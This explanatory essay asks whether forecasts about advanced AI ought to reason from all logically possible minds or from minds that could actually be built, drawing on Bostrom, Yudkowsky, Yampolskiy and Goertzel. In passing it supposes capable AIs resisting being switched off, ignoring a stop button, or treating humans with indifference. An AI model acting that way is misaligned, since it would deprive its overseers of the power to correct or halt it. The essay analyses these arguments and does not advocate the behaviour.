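# Reference Classes for Reasoning about AI Minds: All Logically Possible Minds or Minds That Could Be Built

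## What a reference class of minds is and why the choice matters

A reference class is the set of cases someone uses to estimate a frequency or form an expectation about a new case. An insurer pricing a policy for a new driver looks up the accident record of other drivers of the same age, who are the reference class. People who try to predict the behaviour of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have a harder task, because the systems that concern them most do not exist yet and so have no record. In many of their arguments, they therefore start from a set of minds, real and imaginary, and ask what is true of all, most or some of them.

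People often use one of two reference classes. The first contains every mind that anybody could describe without contradiction, and the second contains only the minds that some real process could build with the matter, energy, time and computation available to it. There are far more describable minds than buildable ones, and what is true of most describable minds may be false of most buildable ones. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about possible minds and still expect different things of the next AI because they are using different reference classes.

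Writers on the subject do not always distinguish all logically possible minds from minds that could be built. The roboticist Murray Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, takes his title phrase from the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. The phrase covers the animals on Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and AI in all the forms people might build, so one of its groups is already defined by what can be built. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considers all logical possibilities, without reference to a builder. He describes human beings as a small, tight cluster among them, in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours.

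The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy also begins with a large space in *The space of minds*, a short essay of November 2025, where animal intelligence is a single point or a little cloud. But he bases his claims about large language models, the text-trained systems behind today's chatbots, on the pressures that shape them: imitation of human text, reinforcement learning (training by reward) on sets of tasks, and commercial selection for whatever users approve of. He infers a tendency to flatter from the commercial pressure, without relying on the size of the space. Karpathy is reasoning about a trained-in class, meaning the minds that a given training method, data and budget would produce, each weighted by its probability.

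### Minds, goals and kinds of possibility

In these arguments, a mind is any system that processes information and acts to bring about some outcomes rather than others. A chess program qualifies, but a rock does not. The definition does not require consciousness, which Shanahan treats as a separate question. He defines intelligence as the ability to solve problems and attain goals in a wide variety of environments, and he tends to think a system could reach the human level without being conscious.

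A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A man may save money to buy a house, and want the house so he can live near his grandchildren. If he wants their company for its own sake, that is his final goal. Bostrom imagines stranger cases, such as an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay or to calculate the digits of pi forever.

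Calling an AI "possible" can mean several things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten uses of "cannot", including that a bachelor cannot be married, because of what "bachelor" means, and that a traveller cannot get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. For minds, three kinds of possibility matter most. A mind is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction. It is physically possible if the description is also consistent with the laws of physics, as is a train travelling at 150 miles per hour, an example from the encyclopedia's *The Epistemology of Modality*. It is constructible if some real process could build it with available resources, which has no definite meaning until we specify the builder and the resources.

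### Existence, proportion and probability

Claims about a class of minds also differ in strength, and people often shift from one kind to another when arguing. An existence claim is that at least one mind in the class has some property P. A proportion claim is about the share of the class that has P, as in "most possible minds have P". A probability claim is about a particular case, as in "the next AI will probably have P".

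A pack of 52 cards shows how much an existence claim, a proportion and a probability can differ. The manufacturer's order is one of the possible orderings, so the claim that such an ordering exists is true. It is one of about 8 × 10^67 orderings, so its proportion is almost zero. Yet anyone who opens a new pack will almost certainly find the cards in that order, because a machine arranged them that way.

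A distribution connects a proportion to a probability. It assigns a probability to each member of a class, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability that the next AI has P is the sum of the probabilities of all the minds that have P. A uniform distribution gives each mind the same probability, so the sum equals the proportion of minds that have P. Under any other distribution, the sum may be higher or lower than that proportion. For example, thorough shuffling makes all orderings of a pack of cards roughly equally likely, but a packing machine does not. The step from "most possible minds have P" to "the AI we build will probably have P" is a random-draw inference. It is sound if the process that selects the mind makes all possible minds roughly equally likely, or at least if its selection is unrelated to P.

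Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a good test of the distinction because readers often mistake it for a forecast. He claims that, in principle, a mind could pair almost any degree of intelligence with almost any final goal. This means only that a mind with each such combination is possible, and he warns in a footnote that logical possibility does not make a combination easy to produce in practice. He bases predictions on other evidence. If we know who will build an agent and what goals they want it to have, and they have the skill to install those goals, we can predict something about its behaviour before it exists. He also holds that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This is a claim about minds that could be built, so it needs support from something other than the orthogonality thesis.

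Every buildable mind is also a logically possible mind, so some claims about one class carry over to the other. If all logically possible minds had a property, all buildable minds would have it too. If some buildable mind has a property, then some logically possible mind has it. Claims about "most" minds don't carry over in either direction. A property could belong to nearly all logically possible minds but no buildable ones, or to nearly all buildable minds but few logically possible ones. Arguments that rely on "most" therefore depend heavily on the choice of class.

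### The reference class problem

Choosing a reference class is an old difficulty in the philosophy of probability, and it arises even with good data. Suppose a 60-year-old roofer with a heart condition wants to know his chance of living to 80. To use invented figures, 60% of men his age live that long, but only 50% of roofers his age and 30% of people his age with his heart condition do. All three figures can be true, and he belongs to all three groups. Philosophers call the question of which figure to use the reference class problem.

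In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, Alan Hájek considers his own probability of living to eighty. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor with two vowels in his surname, and the survival rate presumably varies across most of these classes. Frequentists identify probability with relative frequency in a class, so on their view Hájek has no single probability of reaching eighty, but one as a male, another as a non-smoker, another as a male non-smoker, and so on. Richard von Mises, a strict frequentist, accepted this and held that "probability of death" has no meaning for a single person. Some critics reply that this ignores the problem instead of solving it. Hájek notes that one can argue that other accounts of probability face versions of the same difficulty.

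The usual advice is to use the narrowest class with enough records. This is reasonable because people in a narrower class resemble the man in more respects, but adding too many details leaves a class of one, with no record at all. The advice also doesn't help us choose between roofers and heart patients, because neither group contains the other. We would need figures for roofers with heart disease, which might not fall between 30 and 50. Until we have them, we have to use what we know about causes to judge which details matter. Heart disease, unlike the number of vowels in a surname, presumably has a large effect on survival.

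Like the man, a future AI will belong to several classes: logically possible minds, minds that computers can run, perhaps trained neural networks, and things made by one company. Members of the narrower classes resemble it more closely, but people have observed fewer of them, and none of those observed are far more capable than today's systems.

Counting possible minds also differs from insurance because an insurer counts people who actually lived and died, while most possible minds have never existed. Even a count of real things can fail to be a probability. Hájek gives the example of a class containing himself, the Eiffel Tower, Mount Everest and the southernmost sandcastle on Santa Monica Beach. Half the members are under seven feet tall, but it would be odd to conclude that his probability of being under seven feet, relative to that class, is one half, since the count has no bearing on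 how tall philosophers grow.

People often turn a count of possibilities into a probability by using the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives the same probability when there is no reason to favour one over another. This works well for a prize behind one of three doors, but badly when there is more than one way to divide up the possibilities. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, and we want the probability that a cube has a side of half a foot or less. If we spread probability evenly over side length, the answer is 1/2. A cube with a side of half a foot has a face area of a quarter of a square foot and a volume of an eighth of a cubic foot, so spreading probability evenly over face area gives 1/4, and over volume gives 1/8. The same problem arises for minds. We could spread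 probability evenly over programs, goals or patterns of behaviour, and there is no reason to expect the answers to agree.

The class of describable minds is also plausibly infinite, since a description can be any length, and this makes "most" harder to define. An endless list has no uniform distribution, because probabilities must add up to one, and equal probabilities would add up to infinity if positive and to zero if zero. Even the proportion can depend on the order of counting. When the whole numbers are listed in their usual order, the running share of even numbers approaches half, but if one puts an even number only in every fourth place (1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on), it approaches a quarter, although every number still appears. "Most possible minds" therefore has no definite meaning until one states how to count or weight the minds.

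### A catalogue of a million designs

A finite example shows how much the choice of class matters. Suppose a catalogue contains 1,000,000 designs for minds, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are benign, meaning that they would do people no serious harm if somebody ran them. A group of engineers with a fixed budget can build only 1,000 of the designs, and 300 of those (30%) are benign. The engineers also run tests and discard designs that frighten them, so the probability that they build a benign design is 80%.

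The claim that some design is benign is true whichever class we use, but it tells us very little. The three percentages are all correct, but they measure different things, and only the 80% is the chance that the engineers' product is benign. Giving 0.1% as that chance would understate it by a factor of 800. The engineers do not have to be especially careful to raise the figure from 30% to 80%. They need only be about nine times as likely to pick any given benign design as any given harmful one, since 80% spread evenly over 300 benign designs gives each about 0.27%, and 20% spread evenly over 700 harmful ones gives each about 0.03%.

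The larger jump, from 0.1% to 30%, depends on the assumption that buildable designs are much more likely to be benign than designs in general. If being buildable had nothing to do with being benign, an average of one of the 1,000 buildable designs would be benign, rather than 300, and the expected share would stay at 0.1%. Anyone who argues this way about real AI would have to explain why the two properties are linked.

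Suppose instead that all 1,000 benign designs in the catalogue of 1,000,000 are among the 999,000 that the engineers cannot build. The share of benign designs in the buildable class is then zero, so the 0.1% share in the full catalogue overstates the chance of getting a benign design. The engineers' caution makes no difference, because every design they can build is harmful.

| Class and weighting | Chance of a benign design, first version | Chance of a benign design, changed version |
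|---|---|---|
| Whole catalogue, all designs equally likely | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Buildable designs, all equally likely | 30% | 0% |
| Buildable designs, weighted by the engineers' choices | 80% | 0% |

The changed version could arise by chance. If the buildable designs were a random sample of 1,000 from the catalogue, they would include no benign design about 37% of the time. The engineers' choices can also make a benign design less likely, even if the original figures hold. Suppose 300 of the buildable designs are benign, as before, but the harmful ones are cheaper to make and sell better. The engineers might then have only a 5% chance of choosing a benign design, well below the 30% chance from a random pick among the buildable designs.

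Someone who thinks the two versions of the table are equally likely to be true should put the chance of a benign AI at 40%, the average of 80% and zero. To improve that estimate, they need to learn about the 1,000 designs that the engineers can build and how the engineers choose among them. A more exact count of the other 999,000 would help only if it revealed something about the 1,000 that can be built.

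## The space of all possible minds

The phrase "the space of possible minds" first named a research programme and later became part of an argument about AI. Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" in 1984. In *The Book of Minds*, the science writer Philip Ball (2022) describes the paper as a call for more systematic thinking about a vague idea. Sloman thought there was clearly more than one sort of mind, and he wanted discussions of the subject to take account of research on animal cognition, AI and computer systems.

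Sloman did not want to divide the world into things with minds and things without them. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) reports in *The Universe of Minds* that Sloman saw many discontinuities in the space, rather than a smooth continuum or a simple split. Sloman proposed to survey what different minds can do, and then to explain their abilities by studying different virtual machines. A virtual machine is a machine defined by the operations it carries out, whatever its hardware. A chess program, for example, is the same virtual machine on a phone and on a laptop. The number of minds hardly matters for this programme, which concerns the similarities and differences between them.

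### Yudkowsky's map

The size of the space is central to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008). People kept asking Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, what AIs would be like and what they would do. He called this a trick question because it assumes that AIs form a natural class, a group whose members have enough in common that studying a few reveals something about the rest. Humans form a natural class because they share a brain architecture. Yudkowsky uses "AI" for a vastly larger range of possibilities, and he compares it to a word for everything that isn't a duck. Carefully studying a teapot and a thunderstorm wouldn't help anyone predict what another thing that isn't a duck would be like.

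Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a map of nested regions inside a sphere. All humans fit into a tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species can't differ much from one another. An ellipse around the dot holds transhuman minds, which might be much smarter than we are but would still recognisably be people. A larger region holds posthuman minds, which are anything a transhuman might grow up into. The rest of the sphere contains minds in general, including AIs too odd to count even as posthuman. The sphere sits inside a larger space of optimisation processes, where he puts natural selection, which produces complex organisms without being a mind. He thinks AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-maximising agent, arguably belongs there too.

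The map is only a sketch of which groups of minds contain which others. Nobody has measured the dot or the sphere, and Yudkowsky needs a number to show that claims about all minds are risky.

### A trillion bits

He considers only the minds whose makeup someone could specify in a trillion bits or fewer, where each bit is a 0 or a 1. This limit makes the class finite, so it avoids the problem with proportions in an infinite list. A string of a trillion bits can take 2^1,000,000,000,000 forms, a number with about 301 billion digits. Many of those strings would not specify a mind, but even if only one in a billion billion did, the number of minds would still have about 301 billion digits.

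In Yudkowsky's terms, a claim that all minds do something has two to the trillionth power chances to fail, because a single exception makes it false. A claim that at least one mind does something has just as many chances to be true. His "primary moral" is to resist the temptation to generalise over all of mind design space. Being sure that no AI could care about human beings is therefore the same mistake as being sure that every sufficiently clever AI would. The argument contains no claim about what most minds would do.

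A day later, in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky used the count to claim that for every argument, however convincing we find it, there seems to be at least one possible mind that doesn't accept it. He was replying to people who believed that programmers need not give an AI any moral principles, because any AI would inevitably discover and accept the same great principle.

He backed this up with a thought experiment that does not depend on counting minds. Suppose that a mind contains a transistor whose output of +3 volts at a certain moment signals that the mind has accepted some argument. Engineers could build a nearly identical mind in which, at that moment, a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under the transistor and sets the output to −3 volts, which signals refusal. Any small device that reverses the signal would have the same effect. The second mind would refuse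 the argument however good it was, because an argument can affect a mind only through the mind's own parts.

A mind also doesn't have to be defective to disagree with us, because two minds can reason equally correctly from different starting beliefs. Yudkowsky imagines someone who draws four red balls and one white ball from a barrel and gives the next ball a 5/7 probability of being red. This follows from Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of red balls and two to the total, giving (4 + 1)/(5 + 2). Another mind could use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities from evidence, and arrive at 2/7. It would do so if it started out certain that the barrel held six red and six white balls and that nobody puts a ball back, since two red balls and five white ones would then remain.

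A later restatement, Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, replaces the trillion bits with at least a billion yes-or-no design choices, which gives at least 2^1,000,000,000 designs. It criticises picturing AIs as a weird tribe across the river with peculiar customs that we could ask about. Unlike the 2008 post, it explicitly allows us to think about properties that most designs might have. It also argues that, because the space is so large, we may be able to find an unusual design that lacks a common property we dislike. For example, if most capable minds would resist being switched off, engineers could still look for one that would not.

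### Minds as whole numbers

Yampolskiy goes further and offers a proof that the space is infinite. He assumes materialism, the view that minds are wholly physical, and infers that software could accurately simulate any human or animal mind. This inference also requires that a computer can simulate whatever physical processes matter to a mind. He then treats the space of minds as the set of programs that behave intelligently when given a suitable body, real or virtual. Every program is a finite string of 0s and 1s, which represents a whole number, so there cannot be more minds than whole numbers.

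To show that there are infinitely many possible minds, he takes a mind M whose favourite number is N, copies it, and changes the copy's favourite number to N + 1. He can repeat this forever, making a new mind each time. The set of minds is therefore countably infinite, meaning that it never ends but its members could be listed in an order that reaches any given one after a finite number of steps. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's finite figure because larger numbers take more bits to store, so under a limit of a trillion bits the series of favourite numbers eventually runs out.

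Yampolskiy also describes producing the list by going through the whole numbers and keeping each one that encodes a mind. Checking them is difficult because, by Rice's theorem (1953), no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy suggests putting an arbitrary time limit on the check, but this could wrongly exclude a mind that takes longer to show any intelligence. So although we can prove that the list is endless, we have no general way to work out what share of programs belong on it, let alone what share of those would be friendly.

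The proof also depends on Yampolskiy's generous rule that knowing a single unique fact is enough to make two minds different. By this rule, a woman who learns her neighbour's name becomes a different mind, and he acknowledges that his idea, taken to the extreme, has this consequence. He offers another proof in which each mind pauses after every computational step, the first for one nanosecond, the second for two, and so on. All these minds would eventually give the same answers to the same questions.

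Whether such variants should count separately depends on what we want to know. How fast a pilot thinks matters a great deal, and Yampolskiy notes that fast minds would dominate slow ones in the same environment. But someone who wants to know whether AIs would harm people learns nothing from an infinite series of harmless minds with different favourite numbers. The proof shows that there are infinitely many minds, but they could all be almost identical.

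Trivial variants can also distort a proportion. Suppose there are only two designs, one gentle and one violent. The gentle design's specification has 20 spare bits that don't affect how it treats people, and the violent design's has 10. The gentle design then comes in 1,048,576 versions and the violent one in 1,024, so 99.9% of the minds are gentle. If we swap the numbers of spare bits, 99.9% are violent, although each design treats people exactly as before. Counting patterns of behaviour instead of programs would remove only some of this duplication, because a mind that says its favourite number is seven still behaves differently from one that says eight. We therefore have to decide which differences matter before we count.

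### Shared parts and shared causes

Readers of *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* raised the related problem that a large variety of designs need not mean a large variety of behaviour. Yudkowsky's post opens with ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine that is essentially the same in animals, plants and bacteria. He argues that all known life shares such parts because evolution can rarely change a gene once many other genes depend on it. AIs need not share such an inheritance, so any two of them might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

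Phil Goetz agreed that the space of possible minds is very large but called this argument for it invalid. He wrote that ATP synthase is a building block that life uses to make very different things, much as the word "the" appears in English poems, novels and legal documents. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, two works of literature from different countries might be less similar than *Hamlet* is to a restaurant menu. Another reader replied that evolution locks old parts in place and that AI designers face no such constraint. That may explain why organisms share parts, but it doesn't answer Goetz's point that shared parts reveal little about behaviour. Differences in parts also reveal little about behaviour, since a mechanical calculator and an electronic one give the same answers with almost no components in common.

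Some months later, another commenter challenged the trillion-bit argument itself. The commenter argued that it works when a property corresponds to one particular bit in the mind's specification, but isn't convincing for higher-level properties, which arise from many parts working together. The phrase "two to the trillionth power chances" misleadingly suggests that each mind has an independent chance of having the property.

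Suppose engineers make 30 yes-or-no choices when they design a robot, which gives 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible designs. Someone claims that every one of these designs will stop when a person presses its red button. If each design has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ignoring the button, we should expect about 1,074 exceptions. The chance of no exceptions is about 1 in 10^466, so the claim is almost certainly false.

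Now suppose that all the designs use the same stopping circuit, and that the 30 choices only affect things like paint, wheels and voice. The circuit has a one-in-a-million chance of being faulty. If it works, all 1.07 billion designs stop, and if it is faulty, none of them do. The average number of exceptions is still 1,074, but the claim now has a 99.9999% chance of being true. The number of designs doesn't affect this chance, because they all depend on the same circuit.

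There are also cases in between, where only some of the choices affect whether a design ignores the button. Designs that agree on all of those choices form a group, and either all of them ignore the button or none do. The table gives each group its own one-in-a-million chance of ignoring it.

| Choices that affect the button | Groups of designs | Chance that at least one design ignores the button |
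|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 65% |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | almost 100% |

Every row has the same 1.07 billion designs. To judge a claim about all of them, we need to know how many of the choices affect the property in question, and we can't learn this from the size of the catalogue. The commenter's exception is a property that depends on a single bit. For example, if one of the choices is whether to connect the button at all, half the designs will certainly ignore it, so the claim would be false even in a catalogue of two designs.

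### Claims about every mind

Some claims about all minds are true however many minds there are. The same commenter gave the halting problem as an example. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If minds are programs, no mind can do this either, even if there are two to the trillionth power of them. Another reader correctly replied that Yudkowsky had qualified his statements. He had written only that some mind has "almost any kind of logically consistent property". This qualification protects his conclusion from the example, but it also means that we must know whether a property is consistent with the rest of a mind's makeup before we can conclude anything from the number of possible minds.

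Other claims are true because of what it takes to belong to the class. Every program that reliably beats good chess players responds to its opponent's moves, because one that ignored them would soon lose. One reader of the 2008 post complained that Yudkowsky had overlooked convergence of this kind among increasingly general intelligences. The reader argued that all optimisation processes have to approximate something like Bayesian decision theory, and that curiosity, altruism and egalitarianism are also convergent to some extent. The case for curiosity is plausible if it means seeking out useful information. The case for altruism is weaker, since it relied on social creatures that evolve together and deal with one another repeatedly, and an AI might have no such history.

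Someone can also make a claim about all minds true by definition, by refusing to call anything that contradicts it a mind. Yudkowsky had seen people try this. It offers little reassurance, because a system that the definition excludes could still mismanage a power station.

The objection about independence doesn't apply to the grey man, because Yudkowsky constructs the exception instead of inferring it from a large number. One small device lets the designer choose whether a mind accepts a given argument, so acceptance can depend on a single bit. A mind with one reversed output is as capable as before at nearly everything else, but if engineers reversed thousands of outputs, it would fail at so many tasks that nobody would call it intelligent. The construction is therefore a good reply to the claim that every intelligent mind would accept a given moral argument, but a poor reply to the claim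 that every intelligent mind learns from experience.

Considering the wide class also helps people avoid imagining AIs as human. In *Mind Design Space*, Zack_M_Davis and Vladimir_Nesov (2009) point out that we can safely assume a lot about a human stranger, such as that he feels anger and sadness, can see and hear, and speaks a language, because humans inherited the results of the same evolutionary pressures. A random alien or AI would not have undergone those pressures. Yudkowsky suspects that when people feel sure what any mind would do, they have usually imagined themselves in its place. He concedes that their answer is true of at least one mind, their own.

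This is a reason to distrust one kind of evidence, but it leaves open how human any particular AI will be. An AI that shares the causes of some human trait may well share the trait. One reply to the 2008 post argued that if brain-like designs prove to be the most practical route to general AI, it would be silly not to anthropomorphise. The language models that Karpathy describes are connected to us in a different way, because they learn by imitating human text.

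When MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] The Design Space of Minds in General*, reopened the discussion, a reader called stcredzero asked about a much smaller set, the AIs that a few tens of thousands of researchers are likely to produce in the near future. Another reader, wedrifid, rejected an inference about AIs that torture simulated people because it treated an AI as a random draw from mind space, and nobody would be picking one at random.

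## From "most possible minds" to "the mind we should expect"

The inference that wedrifid rejected treats an AI as a random draw from mind space. The best-known argument of this kind concerns indifference to human beings, and it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most possible minds are indifferent to human beings.
2. We can treat the AI that people will build as a draw from the possible minds.
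3. Therefore, the AI that people build will probably be indifferent to human beings.

An indifferent mind need not dislike people, but it considers them only when they help or hinder something else it wants, much as a builder considers the ants on a construction site.

In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2010) discussed this argument as part of a larger one. The Singularity Institute, a research organisation whose founding Yudkowsky had led, later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Goertzel often met the view there that anyone who builds an advanced general AI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race, and he named this view the "Scary Idea".

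He had found no clear written argument for this view, so he put one together from what its supporters said. His text on the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies website lists four ingredients. The first is that a mind picked at random from the space of all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to humans. The second is that human values are complex and fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon go wrong. The third is that an AI of a certain ability could quickly improve itself beyond human control. The fourth is that this rapid self-improvement would probably end badly unless the AI started from a provably friendly design.

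Goertzel called the first ingredient "reasonably plausible", though he wasn't convinced of it, and he agreed much less with the other three. His essay omits an objection that he says he had already been making in conversation for years. When a guest speaker from the institute used the random-mind argument in a class he co-taught at Rutgers University in 2010, he replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. She then argued instead that even a small risk of destroying humanity calls for great care. That may well be right, but it concerns how much risk people should accept, while the random-mind argument was meant to establish how large the risk is.

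Goertzel repeated the objection in *Superintelligence* (2015), a review of Bostrom's book of that name. He wrote that a random mind quite possibly wouldn't care about us, but that "an artificial mind engineered and taught by humans is not random". He accepts the first premise, at least for the sake of argument, and rejects the second.

### The case for widespread indifference

Goertzel thinks the first premise is hard to argue with, since human-friendly minds seem to be a small fraction of physically possible minds. He is less sure that indifference leads to harm. Very advanced AIs might go somewhere we can't detect, and he thinks we can predict this no better than ants can predict what people will do when they settle a new continent.

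In 2010 he had also wondered whether great intelligence tends to bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages a mind from crushing others. A LessWrong reader who discussed Goertzel's essay claimed more definitely that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy. He argued that a mind without it would throw away the gains from indefinite cooperation with people. Another reader asked him how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium. He said he had none, because he couldn't play positive-sum games, in which both players gain, with one. His critics thought a superintelligence might lack empathy for us for the same reason.

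Someone then brought up comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party who is better at everything can gain by trading with a weaker one. Two replies pointed out that this depends on certain assumptions. The gains from trade must exceed the resources spent on trading, which might not hold when a fast machine deals with a slow human. The stronger party must also be unable to turn the weaker one into something more useful. That is a safe assumption between countries, but perhaps not between people and a superintelligence that could reuse their atoms.

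Even if the argument from cooperation worked, it would not refute the first premise. A mind that keeps people alive because they are good trading partners is still indifferent to them in the sense defined above, and it would treat them well only as long as it benefited from the trade.

### "Most" on an endless list

The word "most" in the first premise raises a less obvious problem. If we accept Yampolskiy's generous way of telling minds apart, his proof gives an infinite list of them. "Most" would naturally mean that a mind picked from the list, with every mind equally likely, would probably be indifferent, but the minds on an infinite list can't all have the same chance of being picked.

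The obstacle is again that equal probabilities can't add up to 1. Any positive probability p gives a total above 1 once there are more than 1/p minds, and a probability of zero gives a total of zero. The zero case relies on countable additivity, the standard rule that lets us add up the probabilities of an endless list of separate outcomes. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti rejected this rule. Without it, one can consistently give each mind probability zero and the whole list probability 1. But there are many ways to do this, and if the list has infinitely many friendly minds and infinitely many unfriendly ones, the total probability of the friendly minds can be anything from 0 to 1.

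If we keep the rule, every distribution over the list must be very uneven. As we add up the probabilities down the list, the total approaches 1, so it passes 0.99 after finitely many minds. The infinitely many minds after that share less than 1%. Anyone who talks about a "random mind" from an endless list therefore has to favour some minds over others, even if they don't say which.

We could use the share of friendly minds among the first n on a list, as n grows, instead of a probability. As with the whole numbers, this share can change with the order of the list, and we can make it approach any figure we choose. Suppose again that there are infinitely many minds of each kind, and that we want a friendly share of, say, 73%. We build the list by adding the next friendly mind whenever the share so far is below 73%, and the next unfriendly one otherwise. The number of friendly minds among the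 first n never differs from 0.73 × n by more than 1, so the share approaches 73%, and every mind eventually gets a place.

One participant in an online discussion noticed this problem and proposed listing the programs alphabetically by source code. Shorter programs would have to come first, or the list would never get past the programs that begin with the first letter. This fixes an order, but the answer then depends on the programming language, and the running share may never converge as the list grows.

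### Programs, goals and short descriptions

Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits avoids these problems, because a finite class does have a uniform distribution. We still have to decide what to distribute the probability over.

There are 1,048,576 programs of exactly 20 bits. Suppose a program has the goal of counting sand whenever 5 particular bits have the right values. The other 15 bits can be anything, so 2^15, or 32,768, programs have this goal. Suppose the goal of looking after people is more complicated and fixes 15 bits, so only 2^5, or 32, programs have it. (The two goals need conflicting values in at least one bit, so no program has both.) Sand-counting is then 1,024 times as likely as looking after people if every program is equally likely, but the odds are even if we instead give each goal the same probability.

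This imbalance comes from the complexity of the goals, whereas the similar one in the earlier example of gentle and violent designs came from spare bits that had no effect on how a design treats people. Each extra bit that a goal fixes halves the number of programs with that goal, so counting programs favours simple goals. Raising the length limit doesn't change the ratio. With 30 bits, 33,554,432 programs count sand and 32,768 look after people, which is still 1,024 to 1.

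Some people would welcome this result, because they think we should favour simplicity openly. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, worked out a general way to do so. It gives a program of L bits a weight of 2^−L, which is the chance of producing exactly that program by tossing a coin for each bit. No complete program can be the beginning of another. The programs 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on meet this condition, and their weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on add up to 1. An endless list of programs can therefore have a valid probability distribution, provided that long programs get very little of the weight. A 10-bit program has about a million times the weight of a 30-bit one.

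However, the weights depend on the programming language. Suppose the shortest program for some mind is a billion bits long. We can define a new language in which the single digit 1 encodes that mind and every program from the old language is written with a 0 in front. The new language can express everything the old one could, but it gives that mind half of the possible weight. The same construction works for any mind, good or evil.

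A program's weight can differ between two languages only by a limited factor. If a translator from one language to the other takes c bits, the program's shortest version grows by at most c bits in translation, so its weight falls by a factor of at most 2^c. Solomonoff wanted to predict sequences of data, and this limit is good enough for that because a long enough sequence provides evidence that outweighs any fixed factor. But someone who reasons only from a list of possible minds has no such data, and even a 100-bit translator allows a factor of about 10^30.

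| Weighting | Odds of counting sand against looking after people |
|---|---|
| All 20-bit programs equally likely | 1,024 to 1 |
| Both goals equally likely | 1 to 1 |
| All 20-bit programs equally likely, in a language where counting sand fixes 15 bits and looking after people fixes 5 | 1 to 1,024 |

The language in the last row would be contrived for most purposes. If friendliness were rare in every language that people actually use, that would be some evidence that its complexity doesn't just depend on an arbitrary choice of language. Many people find this plausible, since nobody has managed to define caring about people in a few lines of code. But a goal that takes a long description can still be easy to produce if the builders have a process that supplies it. For example, parents who can't state the grammar of English still raise children who speak it fluently.

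### Builders who choose

The second premise came under attack in a 2010 online discussion about whether anyone needed a formal theory of friendliness before building an AI. One participant summarised the case for a theory by saying that there are huge numbers of types of minds and motivations, so one picked at random would probably have values contrary to ours. Another replied that we care only about minds that people might build, by design or artificial evolution, and that these would be "far from random". A third objected that programmers don't pick programs at random either.

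The first participant tried to repair the premise twice. He first said that "at random" was shorthand for a random choice from the possible minds built by humans. This changes the reference class, so the huge number of other minds no longer supports the conclusion. He then suggested that the first AI would depend on its programmer, whose biases and concern for ethics would be a random sample from the human population. His critic answered that whoever builds the first powerful AI will probably be an expert programmer who can start a company, hire talented people and win customers, and that such people are far from a random sample. It is hard to say whether these traits go with more concern for ethics or less.

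Arguments of the same form are plainly wrong in other fields. A participant in another discussion noted that almost any possible computer program crashes, yet we don't infer that the next program we buy will crash. Another added that almost any string of characters is gibberish, yet most books are readable. The essayist segyges gives the example of phone autocorrect. Checking every possible correction at each keystroke would be intractable, so the software doesn't, and it still does much better than chance.

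A little algebra shows what the random-draw inference takes for granted. Let r be the average probability that the builders choose a given friendly design, divided by the average probability that they choose a given unfriendly one. Then:

odds of getting a friendly mind = (friendly designs ÷ unfriendly designs) × r

The inference assumes that r is about 1. In that case, if one design in a billion is friendly, the builders have about one chance in a billion of getting a friendly mind. With the same share of friendly designs, their odds are about even if r is a billion and about 1,000 to 1 in favour if r is a trillion.

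Writers achieve factors far larger than a trillion. There are about 10^1,431 possible pages of 1,000 characters using 26 letters and a space. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that printed English carries roughly one bit of information per letter, which would mean that about 2^1,000, or 10^301, of those pages read like English. That is only about one page in 10^1,130. An author who writes readable English 99 times out of 100 therefore has an r of around 10^1,132. Since factors this large are possible, we can infer very little from the rarity of friendly minds until we know how good the builders are at finding them.

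Goertzel's objection also doesn't imply that r is large. A process that is far from random can still produce the wrong kind of mind, and builders who chased profit or military advantage might push r below 1. Besides denying randomness, Goertzel expects people to teach and interact with the first general AIs, and he expects these experiences to shape what the AIs become. But he admits that the experiences will probably lead them in directions very different from anything we now expect.

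### Randomness as ignorance

The strongest reply in the 2010 discussion compared the first AI to a coin flip. If we repeated a flip with exactly the same motion, the coin would land the same way, so the outcome isn't physically random. We call it random because we don't know enough to predict it. The participant argued that the first AI would also have definite causes, but its character would be random for us until we had a good idea of which AIs produce good outcomes.

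This answers the claim that a cause is enough to rule out randomness, and even part of Goertzel's objection. Suppose a coin is bent so that one side comes up 80% of the time, and we don't know which. We should still give heads a probability of 50%, the average of 80% and 20%. Learning that a process is biased changes our forecast only when we also learn something about the direction of the bias.

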